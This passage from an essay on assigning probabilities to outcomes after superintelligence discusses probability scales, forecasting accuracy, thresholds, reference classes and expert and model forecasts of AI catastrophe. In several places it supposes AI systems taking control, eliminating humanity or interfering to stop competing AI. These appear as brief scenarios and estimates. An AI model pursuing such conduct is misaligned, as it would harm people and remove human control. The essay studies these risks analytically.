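Official bodies now use similar scales. US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provides a scale for scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The table shows which term each scale provides for three small probabilities.

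| Scale | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | Almost no chance, or remote (1–5%) | No term | No term |
| UK intelligence | Remote chance (above 0% to about 5%) | Remote chance | Remote chance |
| IPCC | Very unlikely (0–10%) | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) | Exceptionally unlikely |

The American scale starts at 1%, so an analyst who must use one of its terms for a one-in-a-million event has to choose "remote", which also covers one in fifty. The British scale officially includes both probabilities under one term. The IPCC scale has a separate term for one in fifty, but "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in a hundred and one in a million.

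The bottom bands cover few percentage points but a wide range of odds. The British band for "likely" runs from about 55% to 75%, so its highest odds are about two and a half times its lowest. The band for "remote chance" runs from one in twenty down past one in a million, a range of more than 50,000-fold. This does little harm when analysts are asking whether a government will fall this year, because few decisions depend on the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. But on a list of outcomes after ASI, most entries might belong in the bottom band, and the scale would not distinguish between them.

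The UK Government explains that its analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data and readers might take a figure like 55% as more precise than it is. That worry is fair for 55%, but it is a weaker reason to use one term for everything from one in twenty down to almost nothing, since a writer can say "between one in a thousand and one in a hundred" without pretending to be exact. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a stated range or a full probability distribution to words wherever there is enough information. They also ask for figures on the most extreme outcomes where possible, because an unlikely outcome can matter a lot if it is large or irreversible.

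Readers also may not use an official table that ties words to numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, so "exceptionally unlikely" may not mean the same thing to a reader when applied to human extinction as to a wet summer. Verma, Howgego and Padma report on a study which found that the IPCC's terms confused members of the public in many countries. The study recommended that the panel print the percentage every time it uses a likelihood term.

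"Implausible" can also mean that there is little evidence about something, which is different from low probability. ODNI guidance distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, and forbids putting the two in the same sentence. A person can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but can also give the departing ASI a 2% chance while admitting that an afternoon's reading might change the figure to 0.01% or 10%. Kent wanted to reserve the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He forbade his colleagues to write "just possible" or "distinctly possible", because a writer who adds those words hints at odds without committing to any.

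### How much accuracy rounding loses

Friedman and colleagues measured the effect of replacing numerical forecasts with coarse categories. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 and named its best 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters.

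The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 60% to an event scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal categories, moved every forecast to the middle of its category, and rescored them. Seven categories resemble the official lists of words, three resemble "low", "medium" and "high", and two resemble writing "we believe" or "we don't believe". The table shows the average increase in the Brier score.

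| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Untrained people lost almost no accuracy by using seven categories instead of percentages, but the best forecasters lost a lot. Some of the largest percentage losses partly reflect how low the superforecasters' scores already were, since lower scores are better. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that does not happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven categories, raises the score to 0.0051, which is almost thirteen times as high but still very good. The superforecasters' median losses were 10%, 55% and 142%, smaller than their average losses.

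Much of the superforecasters' loss with seven equal categories seems to have come from the two ends of the scale. With the official American categories, which are narrower at the ends and wider for "likely" and "unlikely", their average loss fell from 40.4% to 6.1%. Among forecasts in the lowest seventh of the scale, below about 14%, rounding made the superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. For all forecasters, it made scores 3% worse on average but improved the median score by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under a scoring rule that punishes misplaced near-certainty more severely.

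Rounding can help people who are too sure of themselves, and many of these forecasters probably were, since 19% of all the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Forecasters who had an hour's training in probability could make finer distinctions than others, as could those who had answered more questions. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill.

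A former US intelligence analyst takes the opposite view in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, arguing for four probability bands instead of seven. The analyst says that colleagues seldom use the official terms anyway, and argues that broader bands would make their judgements more accurate. Four bands may well be easier to use, but the accuracy claim goes against the tournament results, except perhaps for overconfident forecasters at the extremes.

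For outcomes after ASI, the tournament is only indirect evidence. Its forecasters looked ahead 76 days on average, to events that could be checked later. They also answered in whole percentages, so the results can't show whether anyone can tell a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-million one. They do show that numbers based on judgement can carry information that is lost when they are replaced with words, even on questions with no formula for calculating the answer. Sorting futures into "plausible" and "implausible" uses two categories, the coarsest division that Friedman and colleagues tested.

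### What happens at a threshold of 0.01%

A threshold is easier to examine when its user writes it down. In *60+ Possible Futures*, Bussmann invites readers to suggest scenarios and promises to add any that he considers at least 0.01% likely and that do not substantially overlap with those already listed. The list has grown to 73 scenarios, 51 of which involve AGI. In one of these, "Far far away AI", an AGI finds that it can pursue its goals more easily in a distant galaxy and interferes with humanity only to stop people building a competitor. At a reader's suggestion, Bussmann added "Pious AI", in which an AGI adopts a major religion and perhaps proclaims itself a messiah.

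Bussmann's threshold is unusually low, and stating it gives readers something to dispute. But the list shows only that Bussmann gives Pious AI a probability of at least 0.01%. If all 73 scenarios were mutually exclusive and each had a probability of exactly 0.01%, they would total only 0.73%, and the threshold doesn't determine how the other 99.27% is divided. A scenario's absence is also hard to interpret, because Bussmann may have judged it too unlikely or too similar to another entry, or nobody may have thought of it.

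The threshold also applies to a scenario's overall probability rather than its probability given AGI, since the list includes futures in which nobody builds AGI. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance and applies Bussmann's rule would exclude any scenario that requires AGI if its probability given AGI was below 0.02%. If they later became certain that AGI was coming, they would include such scenarios down to 0.01%, even though the scenarios' probabilities given AGI had not changed.

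A larger difficulty is that people apply a threshold to scenarios one at a time. Suppose a thousand exclusive scenarios each have a probability of 0.0099%. Every one of them falls just short, yet their total is

1,000 × 0.0099% = 9.9%

or nearly one chance in ten that one of them comes true. The person who drew up the list would have been right to reject each scenario under the rule and badly wrong to conclude that the list was almost complete. This is the lottery paradox again, with futures in place of tickets. The figure is close to the most that a thousand such scenarios could hold. If they averaged one in a million each, they would total only 0.1%. Knowing the threshold doesn't help anyone decide between these totals.

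Whether a scenario passes the threshold can also depend on how narrowly it is described. Suppose Pious AI has a probability of 0.03%. If readers had instead proposed a separate scenario for each of five religions, each with a probability of 0.006%, none would have qualified, and the same futures would have been missing from the list. The British officials' rules offer some protection against this, because they make over-specific description a reason for exclusion separate from low probability. Someone with a private list can more simply avoid the problem by grouping everything below the threshold into one entry and giving that entry a probability.

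People often delete the scenarios they rejected as implausible and divide 100% among the rest, which gives the deleted ones a probability of zero. The opposite mistake is to treat the threshold as the estimate, so that "below 1%" becomes "about 1%" when someone repeats it. A person who recorded only "below 1%" also has no starting odds to update with new evidence.

### Limited attention

Thresholds still save a lot of work. Spending ten minutes on each of Bussmann's 73 scenarios would take about twelve hours, and a thousand scenarios would take a month of full working days. Even a careful person has to stop somewhere, and using a stated cut-off is at least more honest than stopping when the scenarios start to feel silly.

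Readers also have limited attention, so listing every conceivable future may leave them less prepared for the few that matter. Kent thought the word "possible" could alert officials to prepare for something important, but only if analysts had not already dulled them with many unimportant possibilities. He also saw no reason to mention sheer impossibilities, such as Yugoslavia cracking off along its borders and disappearing from the face of the Earth.

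These are good reasons for not describing a scenario in detail, but they apply whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion, so they can't be used to estimate that probability. A person who sets a scenario aside to save time can say so and give it a share of the combined probability assigned to all scenarios below the threshold.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Climate researchers have debated a more radical policy of describing scenarios without assigning probabilities to any of them. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century, produced by six modelling teams. It called them all "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The global warming projections based on them, from 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100, therefore came with no indication of how likely either end of the range was.

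The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that anyone who wants to combat global warming has to begin by estimating its probability, according to the summary of his *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). The IPCC (2007) later summarised this side's argument that if experts do not estimate the probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably do it themselves, without the established techniques for controlling biases in human judgement.

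Kent had met such decision-makers. He wrote that when his analysts called something impossible to estimate, their customers would threaten to go to people who knew far less about it. The analysts sometimes gave in and produced figures, but labelled them as assumptions for planning rather than estimates. They once printed a warning in red over a set of tables, in case someone separated the numbers from the caveats.

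Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) defend the other side in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. Nakicenovic was also the first-named author of the report with the 40 scenarios. They argue that climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, what probabilities to give its inputs, or which values to use to rank the results. They say that probabilities drawn from experts may then describe the world poorly and lead governments to prepare for too narrow a range of futures. They add that decision-makers will tend to believe whichever experts' numbers suit their own values and priorities.

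Lempert and colleagues prefer to start with the available policies. Analysts use a computer to generate thousands of possible futures, look for those in which a policy does badly, and then search for low-cost ways to protect against them. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they work out how likely the bad cases would have to be for another policy to be the better choice. In one example, Lempert and colleagues do this for the chance of drastic climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate.

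The three kinds of disagreement that make up deep uncertainty also exist for ASI, probably in a worse form. That is a serious argument against choosing policies by multiplying together somebody's guesses, but a much weaker one for leaving a person's credences unstated. Someone who learns that a policy fails if the chance of an AI dictatorship exceeds 5% still has to judge whether the chance is above 5%. Deep uncertainty doesn't justify a plausibility threshold either, because a person who refuses to put any probability on a scenario has no grounds for saying that its probability is below 0.01%.

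A report can also imply probabilities while declining to give them. The IPCC's report described its illustrative scenarios as "no more or less likely" than any others. Taken literally, that is a claim about probability, and a reader could easily conclude that all 40 scenarios were equally likely, at 2.5% each if the list were complete. A later paper, *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios*, compares the carbon dioxide emissions in several such scenarios with emissions from probabilistic economic and energy models. Its results suggest that SSP5-8.5, a very high-emission scenario from a newer set, is unlikely for the second half of the century.

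## Finding a first number without a track record

Nobody has seen what happens after superintelligence, so no one can look up how often each outcome follows it. A forecaster can instead give every outcome the same probability, use the frequency of past events that seem similar, or adopt someone else's published number. For human extinction, these methods give starting probabilities ranging from practically zero to above 80%.

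### Equal shares

According to the principle of indifference, outcomes deserve equal credence when a person has no reason to favour one over another. This works well when the outcomes are alike. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) gives the example of whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has evidence about this, but everyone should be very nearly 50% confident, because nothing about births favours even totals over odd ones. Elga contrasts this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This situation has no obvious symmetry, so the principle doesn't help in judging how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

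Outcomes after ASI are more like the contents of the bag. Suppose someone wants a credence that nobody will be alive ten years after the first ASI. If they split the probability equally between survival and extinction, extinction gets 50%. If they split it equally among the five combinations of control and population described earlier, extinction gets 20%. They could also treat every whole number from zero to ten billion as an equally likely human population, which gives extinction a probability of one in ten billion and one.

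| What gets an equal share | Credence in extinction |
|---|---|
| Survival and extinction | 50% |
| Five combinations of control and population | 20% |
| Zero, and each length of number from one digit to ten | 9% |
| Every population from zero to ten billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Life and death, for each person separately | Practically zero |

The last row treats each person's survival as an independent coin toss. With eight billion people, about half would almost certainly survive, and the chance that everyone dies would be one divided by a number with about 2.4 billion digits. The obvious fault is that a disaster that kills one person is likely to kill others too. The row above it has a subtler fault, because it gives a strong opinion to someone who meant to start with none. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over every population up to ten billion is 99% sure that at least 100 million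 people will be alive.

No row is more neutral than the others, so the answer depends on how the person counts. Equal shares are still useful as a check. Someone who gives 0.1% to an entry on a five-entry list has reduced its odds from 1:4 to 1:999, a factor of about 250, and can ask what evidence justifies that.

### Reference classes and Laplace's rule

A reference class is a set of past cases whose frequency serves as a starting probability. Insurers use the accident records of similar drivers. Frequencies are harder to use when there are few cases or the event has never happened. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession deals with this. If something happened in *s* of *n* past cases, the probability that it will happen in the next one is

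(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds to the record one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it did not. Laplace derived the rule by assuming that every frequency from 0 to 1 was equally likely and then updating on the record. The rule never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so it satisfies Cromwell's rule.

Suppose someone lists 20 technologies that transformed human life, from farming to nuclear power. None of them killed everyone, so the raw frequency is 0 out of 20. Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 1/22, or about 4.5%, for the next such technology. If the next one is ASI, this is a first number for the probability of extinction. But they could have chosen other reference classes.

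| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades since *Homo sapiens* appeared | About 30,000 | 0 | 0.003% |
| Technologies that transformed human life | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Other kinds of human alive alongside *Homo sapiens* | 4 | 4 | 83% |

The four other kinds are the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, and the small humans of Flores and of Luzon. The arithmetic is correct in every row, yet the highest estimate is about 25,000 times the lowest. Even within one class, the estimate depends on how finely the person divides it. Someone who lists 200 technologies instead of 20, for example by counting the steam engine and the locomotive separately, gets 0.5%.

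Each class resembles ASI in one respect and differs in others. The 30,000 decades show that humans rarely face a natural hazard that could wipe them out, but none of those decades contained an ASI, so the estimate applies much better to the branch without ASI. Earlier technologies were human inventions, as ASI will be, but none could outthink its inventors. The Neanderthals met a rival that may have been more capable, though researchers disagree about how much *Homo sapiens* contributed to their disappearance. They also did not design *Homo sapiens*, whereas people can test and change an AI system before relying on it.

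Past transfers of power are better suited to estimating who will hold control. Suppose a historian examines 12 cases in which a state with far better weapons reached another society, and finds that it took political control in nine. Laplace's rule gives 10/14, or about 71%, for the next case. If most of the conquered population usually survived, this class would put much of the probability on futures in which an AI system runs society and most people live on. But conquerors generally wanted labour and taxes from the people they ruled, and an ASI might need neither.

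In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such reference classes for estimating extinction from AI. They accept that choosing a class always takes judgement. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they use, which is accurate enough for their business. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has defended reference classes even for events that seem unique. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A credence conditional on ASI depends only on the second question, which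 is also the harder one to find a reference class for.

Asteroids, like AI, have never caused human extinction. But astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that the same method would fail for AI. There have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and an extrapolation would probably give a very low probability of extinction that applied only to current technology.

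### LEAP and AIRO

Someone who distrusts their own choice of class can start from other people's forecasts. The most relevant recent ones come from the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within some five-year period (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). They did this for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

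In September 2026 the institute also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models forecast a similar event. The table combines the median LEAP expert's answers with AIRO's first figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
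| LEAP experts, no supposition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models, no supposition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' figure for 2030 is about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and for the later dates it is five times as high. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% mark. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

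AIRO's figures are the medians of forecasts from four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. For 2050 their answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so the choice of model affects the figure about as much as the choice between slow and rapid progress affects the experts' forecasts. The models could easily have found the LEAP results in their searches, which would make any agreement with the experts weaker evidence than it looks. The figures also change because AIRO runs weekly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). That may be why Harford, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), puts the models' figure for 2050 below 5%.

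None of these forecasts is conditional on ASI itself, and the unconditional ones include futures in which nobody builds it. The rapid scenario comes closest, but it requires AI to match people by 2030, including at physical work, which ASI need not do. Even the slow scenario leaves 20 years in which someone could build ASI before 2050. The 5% by 2050 is the most useful figure for someone who wants a credence given early ASI, since it allows about two decades for the consequences to appear.

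The forecast outcome does not match either. A catastrophe that killed 15% of humanity would count, although most lists of outcomes after ASI would put it among the futures in which most people survive. A peaceful AI takeover or a gradual population decline over a century would not count. Someone who adopts the 5% still has to decide what fraction of these catastrophes would kill everyone. If they think one in five would, extinction from a sudden AI catastrophe gets 1%, but the forecasts don't help them choose between one in five and one in fifty.

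A list of outcomes after ASI also has to include disasters that AI did not cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance by 2100 to a catastrophe of this size from any cause, and 10% to one related to AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was 67%, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Panelists who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine.

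Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for "catastrophe" is lower. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. Experts gave 18 of the 24 types of risk they judged more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. LEAP's threshold of 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. A reader who saw "over 10%" in one place and "0.3%" in another, both labelled only "catastrophic risk from AI by 2030", could wrongly conclude that the experts disagreed completely.

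### Forecasts that begin by supposing advanced AI

An older survey comes closer to dividing 100% over outcomes after ASI. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to spread their probability over five grades of long-run impact: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median researcher gave "extremely bad" 5%, and the average was 9%.

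The five grades form a partition, but the answers depend on what respondents value as well as what they expect, as with any list that sorts futures into good and bad. "Extremely bad" also covers more than extinction. The average answers for the five grades total 100%, but the medians may not. The answers are three years old and are best read as a record of opinion at the time. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the survey's own paper on signs that these experts are not accurate forecasters.

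Surveys usually publish little of the reasoning behind each person's number, but individuals sometimes set theirs out. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander supposes that AI has passed a "point of no return", after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass this point will want to. If those systems do not eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that the future is permanently spoiled in some other way, for instance by a regime with abhorrent values or by a nuclear war on the way to ASI. If the systems that want to eliminate humanity always do so, and the 30% applies to the remaining cases, the total for these bad outcomes is

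0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

or 44%, which leaves 56% for everything else.

Readers can adjust these numbers because Alexander explains what they depend on. He would say 50% instead of 20% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. One of his main reasons for hope is that companies could run millions of AI systems no smarter than the best human researchers, and these might solve the alignment problem before any AI becomes too powerful to stop. Someone who doubts this could start nearer 50%. Alexander also writes that he doesn't understand the technical methods well enough to know all their flaws, and that the specialists who do are mostly more pessimistic.

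Another weakness of published forecasts is that the people who make them are not a random sample. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people often become AI researchers because they think AI can change the world, and that forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. They think this biases the estimates upwards. Researchers who want to believe that their work is harmless could bias them downwards, so the estimates are probably biased, but the direction is less certain.

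Forecasters have also said less about stranger outcomes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks considered that AI might seek resources in space rather than on Earth, and treated this as a reason to worry less about extinction. The figures from LEAP and AIRO give no separate probability for it. Someone whose list includes an ASI that leaves Earth can instead compare that outcome with a related one on the list. If they have given 3% to an AI system that stays and keeps a small human population, they can ask whether leaving seems more or less likely, and by roughly what factor.

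### Whether these numbers deserve any weight

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with past frequencies, with a reliable theory of how the event comes about, or with personal judgement backed by a good record. They think all three fail for extinction from AI, because there is no suitable reference class, no theory, and nobody with a record of forecasting anything similar. (How far success on ordinary questions carries over to such events is a question of calibration.) They conclude that these probabilities are guesses that look like measurements. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%. Participants were paid to debate for months, but few changed their minds.

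Pooling the answers may not help. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share, and nobody can tell which kind of error forecasts about outcomes after ASI contain. Shendruk describes an expert's p(doom) as a hunch with a percent sign and thinks that averaging many baseless numbers produces one baseless number. This is too strong as a general claim, because some errors do cancel.

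Gold objects mainly to what people infer from a published number. When a senior employee of an AI company says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate like those epidemiologists made during the Covid-19 pandemic, but epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from. Gold would prefer that AI companies' employees warn people in words and explain how things could go wrong. Harford doubts that a serious conversation about AI should begin with exchanging estimates. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never thought about what form it would take. Even a perfect forecast of demand could have left them unaware that laptops and games consoles were coming.

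Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and think it may even help companies. They object to basing government policy on such forecasts, because they believe a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone can accept this limit on governments and still divide 100% among a list of outcomes for their own use. Harford's story even supports making such a list, since the planners lacked a list of alternatives to the mainframe.

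One reply to the critics is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a government could require a year of extra testing before anyone switches on an ASI, and officials think the delay is justified only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 1,000. If they reject the delay, they are acting as if it would lower the chance by less than that. A reader makes a similar point in the comments under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and the reader asks how anyone could know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

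The reply is correct but proves less than people sometimes claim. The officials' choice shows only whether their credence is above or below 1 in 1,000. Their credence could be 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a billion, and we couldn't tell which from a single decision. For many purposes, a rough number near the threshold is enough.

A stronger reason for stating numbers is that vague words hide disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. Both groups could have agreed that such a catastrophe was "unlikely but worth taking seriously", but their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160, which gave them something definite to argue about.

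If a forecast turns out badly, a number is also much easier to hold against the forecaster than a word like "unlikely". For example, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* puts the chance of AI gaining the abilities in the panel's original slow scenario by the end of 2030 at significantly less than one in a thousand.

Even so, people can interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Because she gave a number, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimist, which would put their cut-off near 0.015%.

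The critics are right that a bare percentage from a well-known person should carry little authority. Their arguments are weaker against a number that comes with the condition it assumes, a definition of the outcome and the reasons behind it, because a reader can check those and change whatever seems wrong.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers would answer the charge of false precision by giving up precise credences. Elga quotes James Joyce, who holds that imprecise credences "are the proper response to unspecific evidence". Joyce thinks someone with almost no evidence, as with the stranger's bag, should hold the set of all credences that their evidence doesn't rule out. Their credence that the next object is toothpaste might then range from 10% to 80%. In Joyce's view, a more powerful mind with the same evidence should also have a range, because the imprecision comes from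 the evidence rather than from a limited ability to calculate.

The usual way to update such a set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains, is to update every credence in it separately. If someone's credence in an AI dictatorship runs from 0.1% to 10%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the low end from odds of 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, and the high end from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%. But if someone is completely undecided and their set contains every credence between 0 and 1, multiplying all the odds by ten gives back the same set, so no amount of such evidence will narrow it. Ranges for different outcomes can also conflict with each other. If a person gives each of five outcomes a probability between 0% and 10%, the total cannot exceed 50%, even though one of the five has to happen.

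Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. Let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose someone offers two bets on it, one straight after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. A person with a precise credence *p* in H expects to gain 15 − 25*p* dollars from Bet A, which is positive if *p* is below 60%, and 25*p* − 10 dollars from Bet B, which is positive if *p* is above 40%. Every number is below 60% or above 40%, so this person always wants at least one of the bets. But if someone's credence runs from 10% to 80%, each bet has an expected gain at some points in that range and an expected loss at others. It seems they may reasonably turn down the first bet and then the second, and so give up a guaranteed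 $5.

Elga considers several ways out. The person could bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then they have to value every bet exactly, which is what they wanted to avoid. They could let their range narrow whenever they act, but then someone who puts on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather. Or, having rejected Bet A, they could resolve to accept Bet B. Elga answers that Bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not anyone offered Bet A first, so a person who cares only about money can't be required to accept it in one case and free to refuse it in the other.

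Other philosophers are unconvinced. Isaac Levi, who proposed the test of serious possibility, accepts that a rational person may turn down both bets. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can still make reasonable sequences of choices. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also thinks that Elga has not made his case.

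The dispute has limited bearing on a list of outcomes after ASI, because both sides allow a single number for each outcome. Elga's argument requires each person to have a definite credence, but two people with the same evidence could have credences of 2% and 9%. Joyce's side lets people name a number when a decision or calculation needs one. A person can therefore give each outcome a single figure, with the figures adding up to 100%, and record separately how little evidence supports each one.

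### Showing how little evidence a number rests on

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two figures, Belief and Plausibility, alongside or instead of a probability. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in a star is 1/6, the share of sides known to have one. The Plausibility is 4/6, the share that could have one, because only the two blank sides are ruled out. If stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the seen ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3.

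Most of the possible outcomes of ASI are unknown. Lohn shows that a 25% probability of catastrophe could come from someone with strong evidence who assigns 0.25 to catastrophe, 0.75 to no catastrophe and nothing to "don't know". It could also come from someone who assigns 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to no catastrophe and 0.996 to "don't know". A policymaker would want to treat these people differently, for instance by paying for research in the second case, but cannot tell them apart from the percentage alone.

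The method is weak at combining opinions. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, their combined Belief is about 4% or 3%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that people may also be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice with them. Even without the mathematics, it is still useful to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is on each side.

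Lewis (2023) suggests a simpler approach in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. People should state their best number and how far they would expect it to move if they learned or thought more, which he calls its resilience. Someone might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, but add that five more hours of work would probably shift the figure by 6 points. Rounding 12% to "about 10%" would discard part of the estimate, carry an error of one sixth into every later calculation, and still leave the listener unsure whether "about" means one point or ten.

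Two credences of 50% can also differ in resilience. Further thought will hardly change a person's 50% credence that a coin will land heads, but if they are 50% confident that it is now morning in a town they have never heard of, a few seconds on the internet will move that figure to nearly 0% or 100%. Most credences about ASI are somewhere between these two in resilience. When no one will ever learn the true probability, Lewis suggests guessing what a better forecaster would say, for example "12%, but the typical superforecaster could be anywhere from 0% to 45%".

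If a person expects an afternoon's reading to raise or lower their credence on average, they should change it now. Earlier, someone gave the departing ASI a 2% chance and admitted that an afternoon's reading might change this to 0.01% or 10%. For the 2% to be consistent with that, they must give the 10% figure about a one in five chance, since 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.01% is about 2%.

People often describe how far a small credence might move as a factor, as in "0.1%, but I could be out by ten times either way". If they think both directions are equally likely, 0.1% is too low, because an even chance of ending up at 1% or at 0.01% averages 0.505%, about five times what they said. To stay at 0.1%, they would have to think a fall to 0.01% is ten times as likely as a rise to 1%.

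## Correcting for the way the list is divided

People often give an outcome a different probability when the list is divided differently, even if their beliefs haven't changed. Splitting the outcome into several entries tends to raise its total probability, and leaving it inside "other" tends to lower it. Describing it as a long chain of required steps can push its probability close to zero. Lists of outcomes after ASI are especially prone to these effects because they divide the future in such different ways.

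### Branches that people hardly missed

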